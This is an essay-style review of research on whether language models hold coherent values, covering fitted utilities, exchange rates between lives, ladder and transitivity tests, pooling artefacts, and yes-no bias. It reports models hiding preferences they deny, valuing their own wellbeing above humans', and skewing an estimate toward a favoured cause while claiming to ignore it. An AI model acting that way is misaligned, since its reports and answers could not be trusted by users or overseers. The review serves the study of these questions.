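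If the curve for Japanese lives is U = ln N + 2.3 and the curve for American lives is U = ln N, then one Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, because ln 1 is zero. About 10 American lives would have the same utility, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This is roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. They also found that the model traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

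A single rate can mislead if the two curves have different slopes. If the American curve were U = 0.8 ln N, one Japanese life would be worth about 18 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would be worth about 5,600, or 56 each. Because the curves are logarithmic, modest differences in utility also become large ratios of lives. With both slopes at 1, halving the utility gap from 2.3 to 1.15 would lower the rate from about 10 to about 3.

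Still, these results are the hardest to explain as simple parroting, because few people would endorse such a trade. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked outright, and they take this as evidence of hidden values. The model is also incoherent in another sense, since its choices don't match the principle it professes.

### Replications on newer models

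The basic pattern has held up on models from 2026. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. On average the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the lowest figure for any model and type of outcome was 88.9%. The choices also passed checks for transitivity.

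Ren and colleagues, including Mazeika, used the method for a different purpose in *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which is unrelated to the philosophical paper of the same name. They showed each model pairs of conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that they fitted utilities to 56 models and found that coherence again rose with scale. In twelve models whose internals could be studied, probes predicted 82.9% of preferences, while utilities fitted to the choices themselves predicted 84.6%.

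The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a related method to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and other recent models, ranking people, companies and countries. This kind of fitting always produces a ranking, even when the ranking describes the choices badly, so the dashboard's rankings are not a further test of coherence.

### Whether the ranking holds in new situations

Showing that a model has values, in the sense of dispositions that guide action, takes more than a utility function that fits its forced choices. The ranking that function implies must also hold in new situations and influence what the model does, and there must be no simpler explanation for it. Mazeika and colleagues tested each of these conditions to some extent, but none fully.

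They tested the stability of GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's utilities by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rewording the request, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long extracts of software code. The utilities stayed much the same each time. This is good evidence of consistency, but the models were still answering the same direct question about what they preferred.

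In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rank outcomes differently depending on the task they are doing. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The overall order barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but easy comparisons between very different outcomes raise this figure considerably. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

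Exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate in one context was 2.47 times the rate in another, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

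Some of this may happen because a model writing a Reddit post chooses what such a post would probably say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own ranking. But their results still make it hard to treat "ten American lives for one Japanese life" as a fixed fact about GPT-4o, because a model's exact trade-offs depend on what it is doing, even though the broad order of its preferences is fairly stable.

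### Whether the ranking influences action

The original study came closest to testing action with its question about the burning museum. But naming the painting to save is still a statement about a hypothetical choice, and later studies have used more realistic tasks.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The advice correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when they ranked the recipients low. These results show that the preferences carry over into advice to users, though advising someone where to donate is very similar to choosing which recipient one prefers.

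The link mostly disappeared when the models had to perform tasks. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect in longer tasks that required software tools and web searches, although they had too few trials to detect a small one.

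Zhou and Ackerman tested the same idea with writing, where quality can vary more. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and another for one near the bottom. A panel of other models then picked the better version without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

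| Change to the prompt | Comparison | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

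The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models had room to improve and that the harmful outcomes affected their work, which rules out some easy explanations. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best no matter who benefits, which would hide the effect of their preferences. A conscientious translator would also do equally good work for most clients, but she would probably try harder if many lives depended on it. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not try harder when many lives were at stake, though they did when asked to make an effort.

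Preferences have a clearer effect when a model can bring about the outcome through its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that the estimate would settle a bet, which would send a donation to either a good or a bad cause. Most models' estimates moved towards the side that helped the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet.

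In the giraffe task, Betley and colleagues infer the value from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain. Another of their tasks avoids this problem by first asking models which leisure activities they prefer, then asking them in a new conversation to break a tie by choosing between two activities at random. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models chose their preferred activities more often. A measured preference therefore influenced a choice that the user had asked to be random, though the researchers do not claim that models pursue such values in every context.

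There is much better evidence that models' preferences affect what they choose and recommend than that they affect how hard models work. However, an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

### Simpler explanations

A model could produce coherent choices by reporting what most people prefer. Most people would rather see less poverty than receive a kayak, and a model that had learned this would rank the two that way every time. It would also give sensible values to gambles, name the same favourites in open questions and contain information about how good each outcome is. A better model would predict people's preferences more accurately, so coherence would rise with its score on a knowledge test. We therefore can't tell from the trend with scale whether a model has its own values or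 has only learned what other people prefer. The exchange rates fit this explanation less well, unless they come from patterns in the training text that few writers intended.

A ranking may also be only a response to the question. As a check, Slama and colleagues asked their models to put the recipients in alphabetical order. The models did this almost perfectly, and the resulting order was unrelated to their preferences. So alphabetical order does not explain the preferences, but the check also shows that a model can rank things consistently just because a prompt asks it to.

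Role-play is harder to rule out. Williams argues that experiments like those of Ren and colleagues don't adequately separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgments and role-play. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer the same kind of forced-choice questions while playing various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One model can therefore produce very different sets of utilities depending on its role, and the helpful assistant that normally answers may be another role.

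A defender of the view could reply that nearly every user meets the model in the role of the assistant, so the assistant's preferences matter whatever the model might say in another role. This is a good reason to measure those preferences, but it treats them as the values of a character. Showing that they belong to the model itself would require evidence that they persist when the character changes.

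## The view that the measured coherence is weaker than it looks

Finding a utility function that fits someone's choices may show very little about her values. Ajayi and colleagues take this objection from *Duty and Knowledge*, a 2014 paper by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs. They say a researcher can always fit some utility function to a set of choices between pairs. Taken literally, that is too strong, because no utility function reproduces a cycle. But the researcher can treat some of the choices as random variation, as Thurstone's model does, or describe the options more finely. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. The cycle disappears if "juice when the alternative is tea" counts as a different option from "juice when the alternative is coffee". With enough such distinctions any choices will fit, so the fit shows nothing about what the man likes.

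Meacham and Weisberg (2011) make a related argument about representation theorems in decision theory. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers have often used the theorems to say what a person's utilities are, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that they can't be used for this.

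An exact fit is sometimes hard to get by chance, though. Seven options make 21 pairs, and there are 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in every pair. Wasson and colleagues point out that only 5,040 of these patterns, or 0.24%, match a ranking, so a model that tossed a coin for each pair would almost never produce one. A ranking that reproduces all 21 choices is therefore strong evidence against coin-tossing, but not against an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order.

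Ajayi and colleagues think the real test is whether the fitted preferences extend to new cases. Defenders of the coherence view can point out that the utilities Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted most of the held-out choices, but those choices were new pairs of outcomes already included in the fit. If a fit has placed a kayak above $10 and $10 above a storage account, it can predict the choice between the kayak and the account, but not how a better kayak would rank.

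### The ladder test

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved A to B. To test this, Ajayi and colleagues started with the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and removed those that can't vary by degree, such as a law passing. Claude Opus 4.6 then identified what made each remaining outcome better or worse, and wrote three worse and three better versions of it. For example, if the original outcome was that a village clinic receives a decent generator, the worst version might be a generator that breaks down every day, and the best might be one that never fails. Human checkers revised some of these sets of versions. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 sets, of which 100 remained.

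The test then compared each rung with each outside statement 20 times, ten times in each order, and a curve passed only if the win rate never fell from one rung to the next. The average pass rate was 59.5%, but pass rates varied widely between models. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Curves that never fell, reasoning on |
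|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

These results don't show the rise in coherence with scale that Mazeika and colleagues found. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. The old and very small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues guess that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the small model's preferences more coherent. They didn't test this, and GPT-5.4 was the only family they compared at several sizes.

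They also conclude that reasoning makes models less incoherent. It clearly did for GPT-5.4, where the smallest model with reasoning outscored the largest without it. Other models gained little, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse, so the conclusion rests mainly on one family of models.

The measure passes flat curves, which don't show that a model responds to improvement, and fails curves that trend upward but fall at some point. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its curves are notably flat. A statistical test found an upward trend in only 58% of its curves with reasoning on, the lowest rate of any configuration. Flat curves can be sensible, since a model that puts saving a life above any improvement to a clinic should choose the life against all seven rungs. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed an upward trend in 86% of its curves, yet three quarters of them fell at some point.

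A single small dip, however, fails the whole curve. Each curve has six steps, so if the steps were independent and 8% of them went down, only about 61% of curves would pass (0.92⁶). By this rough calculation, the average score of 59.5% means that about one step in twelve went down. Saying that 40% of curves failed describes the same data but sounds much worse.

The contrast with the models' direct comparisons of two rungs is also less sharp than it looks. Models picked the better rung 97.3% of the time, but this figure covers all 21 pairs on each ladder, and only six of those pairs are neighbours. If all the mistakes fell on neighbouring rungs, which are the hardest to tell apart, the models got about 9% of those pairs wrong, which would be enough to explain the dips. Such mistakes can't explain the results for the full GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which was right in 99.0% of direct comparisons.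 At most 3.5% of its judgments about neighbouring rungs were wrong, while its score of 41.3% implies that roughly 14% of its steps went down. GPT-5.4 therefore sometimes picked the better version in a direct comparison but chose it less often than the worse one when each was compared with something else.

Some dips may also come from the ladders, because if a stronger version brings in a second consideration, a model may have a reason to like it less. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property, and just nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed on all six steps. Ajayi and colleagues kept another 115 whose results were inconclusive, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders come from that group.

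Finally, the models did fairly well on a looser test of prediction. The researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the combinations of rung and outside statement and used it to predict choices in the rest. Their score was the probability that the formula gives a higher rating to a trial in which the model chose the rung than to one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 50%. The formula scored 91.8% on average, against 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the rungs. A model's preferences therefore do extend to new versions of an outcome, in that the model generally chooses better versions more often, but they aren't orderly enough to rely on at each step.

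Models also give inconsistent answers when asked for numbers instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied systems that ask a language model how much a particular person would pay for something, then use the answers to act on that person's behalf. They measured how far six models' answers about flights, flats and hotels departed from the best-fitting utility function, and found large and persistent inconsistencies. These are nonmoral judgments about someone else's tastes, so they bear only indirectly on a model's own values. But exchange rates between lives also depend on how far apart the utilities are, and predicting a model's choices accurately doesn't show that those distances are reliable.

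### The transitivity test

Wasson and colleagues used material closer to everyday morality. They had models compare wrongs described in one sentence each, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Each model made 12 sets of judgments, which covered six bands of severity in both orders of presentation.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit it at 90% on every pair | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
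|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |

Choices made by coin toss would fit a single ranking in about one set in 400, so even Llama's four sets are far from random. The models' main shortcoming is that they don't follow their rankings firmly. DeepSeek's choices fitted a ranking in nine sets, but each of those sets had at least one pair on which it sided with the ranking less than 90% of the time.

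The low scores for mixtures need some explanation, since allowing several rankings might seem to make the test easier. Suppose a model draws a ranking at random each time, and x beats y in 90% of draws and y beats z in 90%. Both must then be true in at least 80% of draws, and x beats z in all of those. In general:

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1

A model that picks x over z only 60% of the time passes the single-ranking test, because 60% is a majority, but no mixture of rankings could have produced its choices.

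GPT-5.2 accounts for three of the four comparisons in which reversing the order of the two wrongs changed neither the ranking nor the places where transitivity failed. In the fifth band of severity, Gemini's ranking almost exactly reversed when the order did, with physical harm going from worst to least bad and disloyalty from least bad to worst. A habit of picking one position would produce this result if every pair followed the order of the same list, so that, for example, the cruelty case always appeared before the loyalty case. Each order would then yield a perfectly transitive ranking that reflected only the list. Some of the sets that fitted one ranking might therefore reflect position habits too.

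The models had to answer without reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would add structure. GPT-5.4's results on the ladder test suggest that for some models it would. The rankings of principles also need some caution, because a model that puts physical harm first may be responding to severity. People rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty in every band. That difference doesn't affect the test of transitivity, which depends only on whether the 21 choices are consistent with one another.

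### How pooling can create coherence

Most studies of models' values average the answers over presentation orders, and often over stories too. Averaging can produce a ranking that isn't in any of the separate sets of answers. Suppose a model compares three wrongs, A, B and C, in pairs, in two sets of questions. The numbers are how often it calls the first of each pair worse.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Pattern |
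|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Set 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A beats B and C, B beats C |

Both sets are cycles, and neither fits a mixture of rankings. Their average fits both a single ranking and a mixture, so someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the model has a mild but coherent view.

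Defenders of the coherence view can reply that this conclusion might be right, because pooling removes noise. Suppose the two sets contain the same questions with the options swapped, and the model has a real preference of 0.65 for A over B, B over C and A over C. Suppose also that listing an option first adds 25 percentage points to the model's chance of choosing it. If set 1 lists A before B, B before C and C before A, the model's answers will match the first row, and swapping the options will give the second. The order effect causes both cycles, and averaging the two sets recovers the model's real preferences.

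If the same numbers came from questions about neighbours in set 1 and soldiers in set 2, the model would have no single view of A, B and C, and the average would not describe its judgments in either setting. Pooling removes noise only when the pooled conditions differ in something irrelevant and push the answers by about the same amount in opposite directions. Researchers can check whether the pushes are roughly equal and opposite. If the model tends to favour one position, that habit should push its answers towards the same slot in every pair, and a ranking fitted to one order should predict the choices in the other order once researchers correct for the push.

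Wasson and colleagues showed how much pooling matters by averaging each model's 12 sets. After averaging, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture although none of its 12 separate sets did, which Wasson and colleagues call an aggregation artefact. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the rankings from individual sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their detailed results show its averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth band of severity, so GPT-5.2 does sometimes express that ranking.

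Averaging can also make a model look less coherent than it was in each condition. If every set of choices fits a mixture of rankings, so does their average, so pooling can create this kind of coherence but never destroy it. Pooling can, however, destroy coherence with a single ranking. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which one set of choices ranks x, y, z and another ranks y, z, x, and the average of the two is a cycle. A cycle in pooled data therefore doesn't prove that the model was incoherent in any one condition.

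Mazeika and colleagues pooled each pair's results over both orders of presentation, so the high accuracy of their utilities doesn't show that a model would rank outcomes the same way whichever option came first. Their examples partly support the reply about noise, since GPT-4o's choice between a car and cash depended on order only when the two were close in value. In some analyses they also averaged exchange rates across models, and the average may not match any single model's rate. Ajayi and colleagues also pooled over order, so a steady preference for one position would cancel out and doesn't explain the dips they found.

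Even where pooling does recover a real preference, each user gets one reply to one wording. If the order of the options decides the reply to the man who asks about his colleague's expenses, it doesn't help him that the average over both orders would have been coherent.

### The gap between principles and verdicts

A ranking of outcomes can be coherent and still conflict with the principles a model states. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, which MINT Lab summarises. It found that the abstract moral views of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 barely predicted their verdicts on specific cases, though this evidence is now mainly of historical interest.

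More recent work suggests that the size of such a gap depends heavily on which answers a model is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. They ranked the values once by asking the models which of two values matters more, and again by which values won when the models resolved 3,000 dilemmas. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

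When the models had to pick a side every time, agreement varied widely. The researchers then let them answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and ranked the values using only the decisive answers. Agreement rose markedly, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. It also tended to be higher in more capable models, which was not the case under forced choice. Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's abstract answers were neutral. Evidently, many of the forced answers had been picks between values that the model would not otherwise have ranked, so it is unsurprising that they failed to predict anything.

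When models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, agreement fell to zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices were left to rank. The agreement of 0.7 therefore describes only a model's firmest abstract preferences and its forced verdicts. The drop isn't clear evidence of incoherence, since someone can consistently say that the choice between honesty and privacy depends on the case and then judge each case on its details.

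Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If the gap came from models overlooking their principles, this reminder should have closed it. Agreement between the rankings and the verdicts rarely improved, and it fell in all the Claude models. So a gap between principles and verdicts remains, though it is smaller in some models than forced choices had suggested.

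The contradictions that Nokhiz and colleagues reported in *Incoherent by Design?* are weaker evidence. Their most quoted figure, 78%, means that seven of nine pairs of replies were contradictory in one scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Across all four scenarios, the average contradiction rate was 25% for duty-based ethics and 22% for utilitarianism, and in two of the scenarios the duty-based replies contained no contradictions.

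Their worked examples also raise doubts about what counted as a contradiction. In one of Llama's replies, the right choice about the mother depended on motives and consequences, and in another it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect her, while considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted these as conflicting, but most people could accept both. The questions also differed, since one asked whether lying to her was morally correct and the other whether telling her the truth was. In a scenario about library funding, one version stated that small rural branches would gain more from the money, and another that spreading it evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should respond differently to those two claims.

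### Exchange rates when the model may be indifferent

The exchange rates between lives are the most striking result of the coherence research, and they come from forced-choice questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of nationalities with GPT-4o, using the same 11 countries and temperature. In one version the model answered on a four-point scale with no middle, so it had to favour one country's people, while the other version added a fifth point for "no preference".

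GPT-4o again valued some nationalities above others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy results largely from how the question is asked, rather than from a deep bias in GPT-4o. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so their experiment reproduces the hierarchy but not the rates.

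The result has two possible readings. GPT-4o may be indifferent, in which case its forced answers don't reveal a preference. Or it may have a preference that it doesn't state when it can avoid choosing, as a biased employer might tick "no preference" on a form. Mazeika and colleagues would favour the second reading, since they already thought that models can hold values they deny. A model with no leaning should split its forced choices evenly, but GPT-4o leaned the same way in two separate studies, which supports that reading.

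A consistent leaning can still be very slight. A person who thinks all lives equal might, if forced to choose between equal numbers, always save people from the poorer country, but switch as soon as the other side had one more life to save. The logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can turn a leaning this slight into a rate of ten to one, which, taken literally, implies that the model would let several people die to save one of a favoured nationality. Their questions also asked which state of the world the model preferred, which is not quite the same as asking whom it would save. News that ten people in a poor country have survived an illness may seem better for reasons other than the worth of their lives, such as what it suggests about medical care there.

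Repeating the original method on newer models can't separate these possibilities. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* applies a similar procedure to newer models, and describes the original finding as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. A more useful experiment would offer unequal numbers, such as one Nigerian life against five American lives, along with a neutral option. A model that uses nationality only to break ties should save the five. If it chose the one, or said it had no preference, indifference between equal numbers of lives could not explain the answer.

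## Whether a changed answer means a changed moral judgment

GPT-4o stopped favouring some nationalities over others once it could answer "no preference", although nothing about the people had changed. Researchers have altered moral questions in many other ways to see whether a model's answer moves. Some of these alterations shouldn't matter to anyone, while others would make a careful person think again. In the case of the colleague who pads her expense claims, they might look like this:

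| What changes | Example | Could it justify a different verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and positions | "Report her" becomes option B instead of option A | No |
| Negation and equivalent wording | "Should I report her?" becomes "Should I keep quiet about it?" | No, provided the questions really are opposites |
| Point of view | "I found out that…" becomes "A man found out that…" | Sometimes, because a narrator's voice carries information about him |
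| Social pressure | The man adds that all his friends would report her | Sometimes, because other people's opinions can be evidence |
| New facts | The man adds that she has paid the money back | Yes |

A changed verdict is always an error when only the labels, positions or wording changed and the meaning stayed the same. For other changes, someone has to work out what a reasonable judge would have done before treating the new verdict as an error.

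### Labels and positions

A model's habit of picking one label can look like a set of moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study by Takemoto in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and a model must choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", each of which kills one group of people or animals and spares another. They gave 50,000 of these scenarios to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With the original labels, the model seemed to favour larger groups, the elderly, men and people of high status.

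When Oh and Demberg then relabeled the same options "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. When they kept the old labels but attached "Case 2" to the scenario printed first, the model strongly preferred Case 1 whatever the case contained.

The reversal was possible because Takemoto's method spread the different kinds of people unevenly across the two labels. If Case 1 spares the larger group in 60% of scenarios, a model that always picks Case 1 will appear to favor saving more lives. With a balanced set of scenarios, some of the models Oh and Demberg tested showed no significant preference on several dimensions. Many of Llama's invalid answers were refusals to choose between two deadly outcomes. Oh and Demberg consider refusal a good response in principle, but the method of calculating preferences discards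 these answers.

### Omission bias and yes-no bias

The best-known comparison with people is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all models from 2024. In Study 1, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

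In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but they also had a stronger omission bias, meaning that they more often favoured doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, so the second figure alone would overstate their altruism.

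Study 2, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. The omission bias remained, and most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. People showed no such yes-no bias. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, identifies GPT-4o as the exception to the models' tendency to answer "no".

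Study 3 found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, using 491 participants for comparison. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" versions was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. A fourth study traced both biases to post-training.

Of these two biases, only the one towards inaction could express a moral view. Saying "no" to both "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" can't, since one of the two has to happen. A model that favours inaction might hold, as many people do, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But the models favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so that principle doesn't explain the whole pattern. The bias could also come from general caution about advising a stranger to change something. That might be a poor policy, but a model that follows it isn't contradicting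 itself.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested negation on a much larger group of models. They had 23 models agree or disagree with proposed decisions in 14 scenarios, from patient confidentiality to the interrogation of prisoners. Each proposal came in four forms. Applied to the expenses case, these would be:

- He should report her.
- He should not report her.
- He should recover the firm's money even if it means reporting her.
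- He should not recover the firm's money if it means reporting her.

Agreeing with a positive form or disagreeing with a negative one counts as endorsing the report. Elkins and Chun asked each form of the question 30 times and subtracted the lowest rate of endorsement across the four forms from the highest. A model unaffected by the wording would score close to 0, and one that reversed completely would score 1. The average was 0.52, and small open models scored 2.2 times as high as commercial ones. Taking the highest and lowest of four rates inflates the score a little, but chance can't account for the average, since a model that chose at random between agreeing and disagreeing would score only about 0.19.

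A more serious problem is that someone can consistently disagree with both "should" and "should not". Suppose a person thinks the man may report his colleague but doesn't have to. They can disagree with both "he should report her" and "he should not report her". Elkins and Chun's rule counts the first answer as rejecting the report and the second as endorsing it, so this person gets the worst possible score despite being consistent. The Reddit questions, as 404 Media describes them, leave a similar gap, because sometimes neither doing something nor not doing it puts a person in the wrong. A high rate of "no" could therefore reflect either a bias towards the word or a moderate opinion that the questions gave no other way to express.

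### Separating the stance from the format

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) offers a way to tell these apart using pairs of opposite questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of reporting her?" 40% of the time, and "no" to "Do you oppose reporting her?" 70% of the time. Both answers favour reporting, so the two figures should be the same if there is no format bias. Their average, 55%, is an estimate of the model's stance. On both questions, the model said "no" 15 percentage points more often than that stance would predict, which is the size of its bias toward "no".

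If the instruction was "answer yes or no", the word "no" was also printed last, so the pull toward "no" may come from its position rather than the word itself. A researcher can test this by asking both questions again with "no" printed first. If the figures are now 50% and 60%, the stance is still 55%, but the pull toward "no" has fallen from 15 points to 5. The effects of the word and the last position add together when "no" comes last and work against each other when it comes first. The word therefore accounts for 10 points, the average of 15 and 5, and the last position for 5 points, half the difference between them.

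Huang reports the full gap between the two figures on a scale from −1 to 1, so the numbers are twice as large. With p₊ for the rate of favouring the act when "yes" favours it, and p₋ for the rate when "no" does:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

In the example, the stance is 0.40 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.10, which is equivalent to 55%. The pull is −0.30, with −0.20 from the word and −0.10 from the position.

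A model's tendency to answer "yes" could still reflect a preference for either the word or the verdict it expresses. Huang therefore also had the models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter meant "yes" and which came first. If a model still tends to affirm whatever it is asked, approving of an act in one question and opposing it in the next, a preference for a particular letter or position can't explain the pattern, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

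This design also handles moderate opinions, which are a problem for the negation tests. Someone who neither approves nor opposes would still choose "no" when the letter B stood for it, showing a clear preference for the negative verdict, while a model drawn only to the word "no" would show no such preference.

Huang tested ten frontier models on 20 dilemmas, most of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. The study ran 1.35 million trials across 23 model configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model could do. The results below are for three models with reasoning off. A negative number in the first three columns means a pull toward "no" or toward the option printed last.

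| Model | Gap with "yes" printed first | Due to the word | Due to the position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything, but it had no detectable attachment to the negative verdict. Nearly all of its large bias was tied to a word and a position on the page. Luna would have passed an ordinary test, but it had the largest verdict attachment, at +0.42. If its stance on an act were exactly 50%, that attachment would lead it to say it approves 71% of the time and opposes 71% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern, with attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations but gaps of only +0.07 and +0.12. A yes-no test could miss a pull toward affirming if an opposite pull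 away from the word "yes" cancelled it.

However, Luna's result depends on how Huang reversed the question. The main experiment changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, Luna's attachment dropped to between +0.07 and +0.13 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So Luna affirms whatever it is asked only for one way of asking, but this still matters to anyone who audits models with approve-or-oppose questions.

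Huang also found at least one statistically detectable pull in each of the 23 configurations, but each configuration went through many separate tests, and some would detect a pull by chance. The main results also come from only 18 dilemmas, after two about a vet were dropped because some models refused to answer them. Repeating the same 18 many more times wouldn't show how models would respond to others. Still, pulls as large as Sonnet 4.5's and Luna's are not in doubt for the questions Huang asked.

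### The narrator's point of view

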